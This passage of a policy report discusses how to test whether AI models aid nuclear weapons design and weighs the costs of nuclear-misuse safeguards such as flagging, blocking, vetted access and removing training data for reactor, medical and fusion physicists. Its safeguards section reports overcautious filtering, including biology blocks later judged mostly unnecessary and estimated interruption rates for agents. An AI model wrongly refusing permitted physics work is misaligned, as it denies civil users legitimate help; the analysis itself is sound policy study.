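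A government could run the trial itself, but it would need a lot of skilled labor. The Nth Country Experiment took a single team about three person-years, so a trial with ten teams using AI and ten working without it would take cleared physicists about 60 person-years. Even a trial of that size would reliably detect only a large effect, and the AI model tested would probably be obsolete by the time it finished.

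The control group is another difficulty, because the only public experiment of this kind succeeded without AI. If most unaided teams would also succeed eventually, the trial couldn't show that AI raises the success rate. It would have to measure whether AI saves time or improves the design.

It also isn't obvious whether the public resources available to the teams without AI should include last year's downloadable models. If they do, each new model may seem to add little even when the total effect is large. For example, if every release cut the time for a task by 20%, five releases would leave

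$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

of the original time. None of the five would look alarming by itself, but together they would save two-thirds of the work. A company deciding whether to release one model cares about the 20%, while a government planning for the next few years should care about the two-thirds.

Tests on civil problems avoid the legal obstacle. The Forum wants to develop evaluations that use no classified information, and a trial in which novices use AI on a shielding problem would be a sensible start. It would show how much AI helps them set up a code and notice mistakes, but not whether they could judge an answer when there are no measurements to check it against. The Washington meeting's advice to test the person and the AI together is useful because a model's score alone can't show whether its user would have spotted an error.

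Outsiders cannot check classified results or repeat the tests, and Anthropic and the NNSA both benefit if people believe that their partnership works. The Nth Country Experiment is a discouraging precedent, since the public waited almost 58 years for confirmation that it had succeeded.

It is also partly encouraging, because the bare fact of success was unclassified. The NNSA could likewise say whether a named model gave its testers meaningful help, without saying what the help was. But a "yes" would draw attention to the model from people seeking to misuse it. The NNSA could reduce that risk by publishing only after the company had fixed the problem or withdrawn the model.

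### What safeguards would cost civil users

Reactor engineers, medical physicists and fusion researchers use some of the same physics as weapon designers, so safeguards against nuclear misuse can get in their way. The cost depends heavily on which safeguard a company or government chooses:

| Safeguard | Main cost to civil users |
|---|---|
| Flag conversations for later review | Some loss of privacy; work continues |
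| Block suspicious requests immediately | Interrupted work when the filter is wrong |
| Give vetted users fuller access | Paperwork and delay; some people don't qualify |
| Leave nuclear material out of the training data | Worse answers for everyone, with nobody to appeal to |
| Publish less about nuclear facilities | Less public scrutiny of safety |

Flagging disrupts civil users the least, because the company reviews a false alarm and the user may never notice. It is also the weakest safeguard, since the model may have answered by the time anyone looks. Blocking prevents the answer, but a false alarm then denies a civil user legitimate help.

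Agents make mistaken blocks more expensive. Suppose a hospital physicist uses an agent to plan the shielding for a treatment room, and the agent sends 200 requests to the model during the job. If the filter wrongly blocks one harmless request in a thousand, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one interruption is

$$1 - 0.999^{200} \approx 18\%$$

At one in a hundred it is 87%. Real errors wouldn't be independent, and would probably cluster in fields that resemble weapons work. Most users would never see one, while someone in neutronics or inertial confinement fusion might see them constantly. An agent that can run a physics code is also most useful to people in those fields.

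Biology filters suggest how many legitimate requests such safeguards can block. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, that Anthropic had cut biology blocks on that model by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. By the company's own revised judgement, most of the earlier blocks had been unnecessary. Nuclear filters might do better, because nuclear conversations are rarer and the NNSA helped to define the warning signs, but Anthropic hasn't published a false-alarm rate for real users.

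Vetted access avoids some of this. Stewart suggested in 2024 letting certain groups bypass the filters, and mentioned nonproliferation researchers as people whose ordinary work a filter could block. Anthropic now has programmes that give approved organisations fuller access for life sciences and cybersecurity. Its November 2026 announcement doesn't mention one for nuclear engineering, perhaps only because its filters rarely interfere with nuclear engineers' work.

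If such a programme became necessary, the Oak Ridge code centre would be an obvious model, because it already registers thousands of users of physics codes by name. Applicants could lie about their plans, as they can at the centre. Filling in the forms would be harder for a student or a small hospital in a developing country than for a large reactor company. Stewart also notes that export controls might require companies to restrict some answers by nationality.

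Removing nuclear knowledge from a model would be the least selective approach. The Forum lists it as an option but says its effectiveness is still an open research question. A filter can tell a reactor question from a weapons question at least some of the time, and a company can correct the filter within days. A model that never learned the physics can't help with either kind of question, and the company would have to retrain it to fix that. A civil user could give the model a manual, as the PHITS tests did, but those tests also showed how poorly a model can do without one.

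Lackner and Kara suggest that governments may need to reconsider how much they publish about nuclear facilities, now that a language model can combine thousands of documents that few people would have read. Withholding this information would have little effect on people who run physics codes, but it would affect people who live near reactors and outside experts who check safety filings for mistakes. Lackner and Kara don't say how much governments should publish, and the right amount will probably differ between a power station whose neighbours want to see its safety analysis and a store of weapons-usable material.
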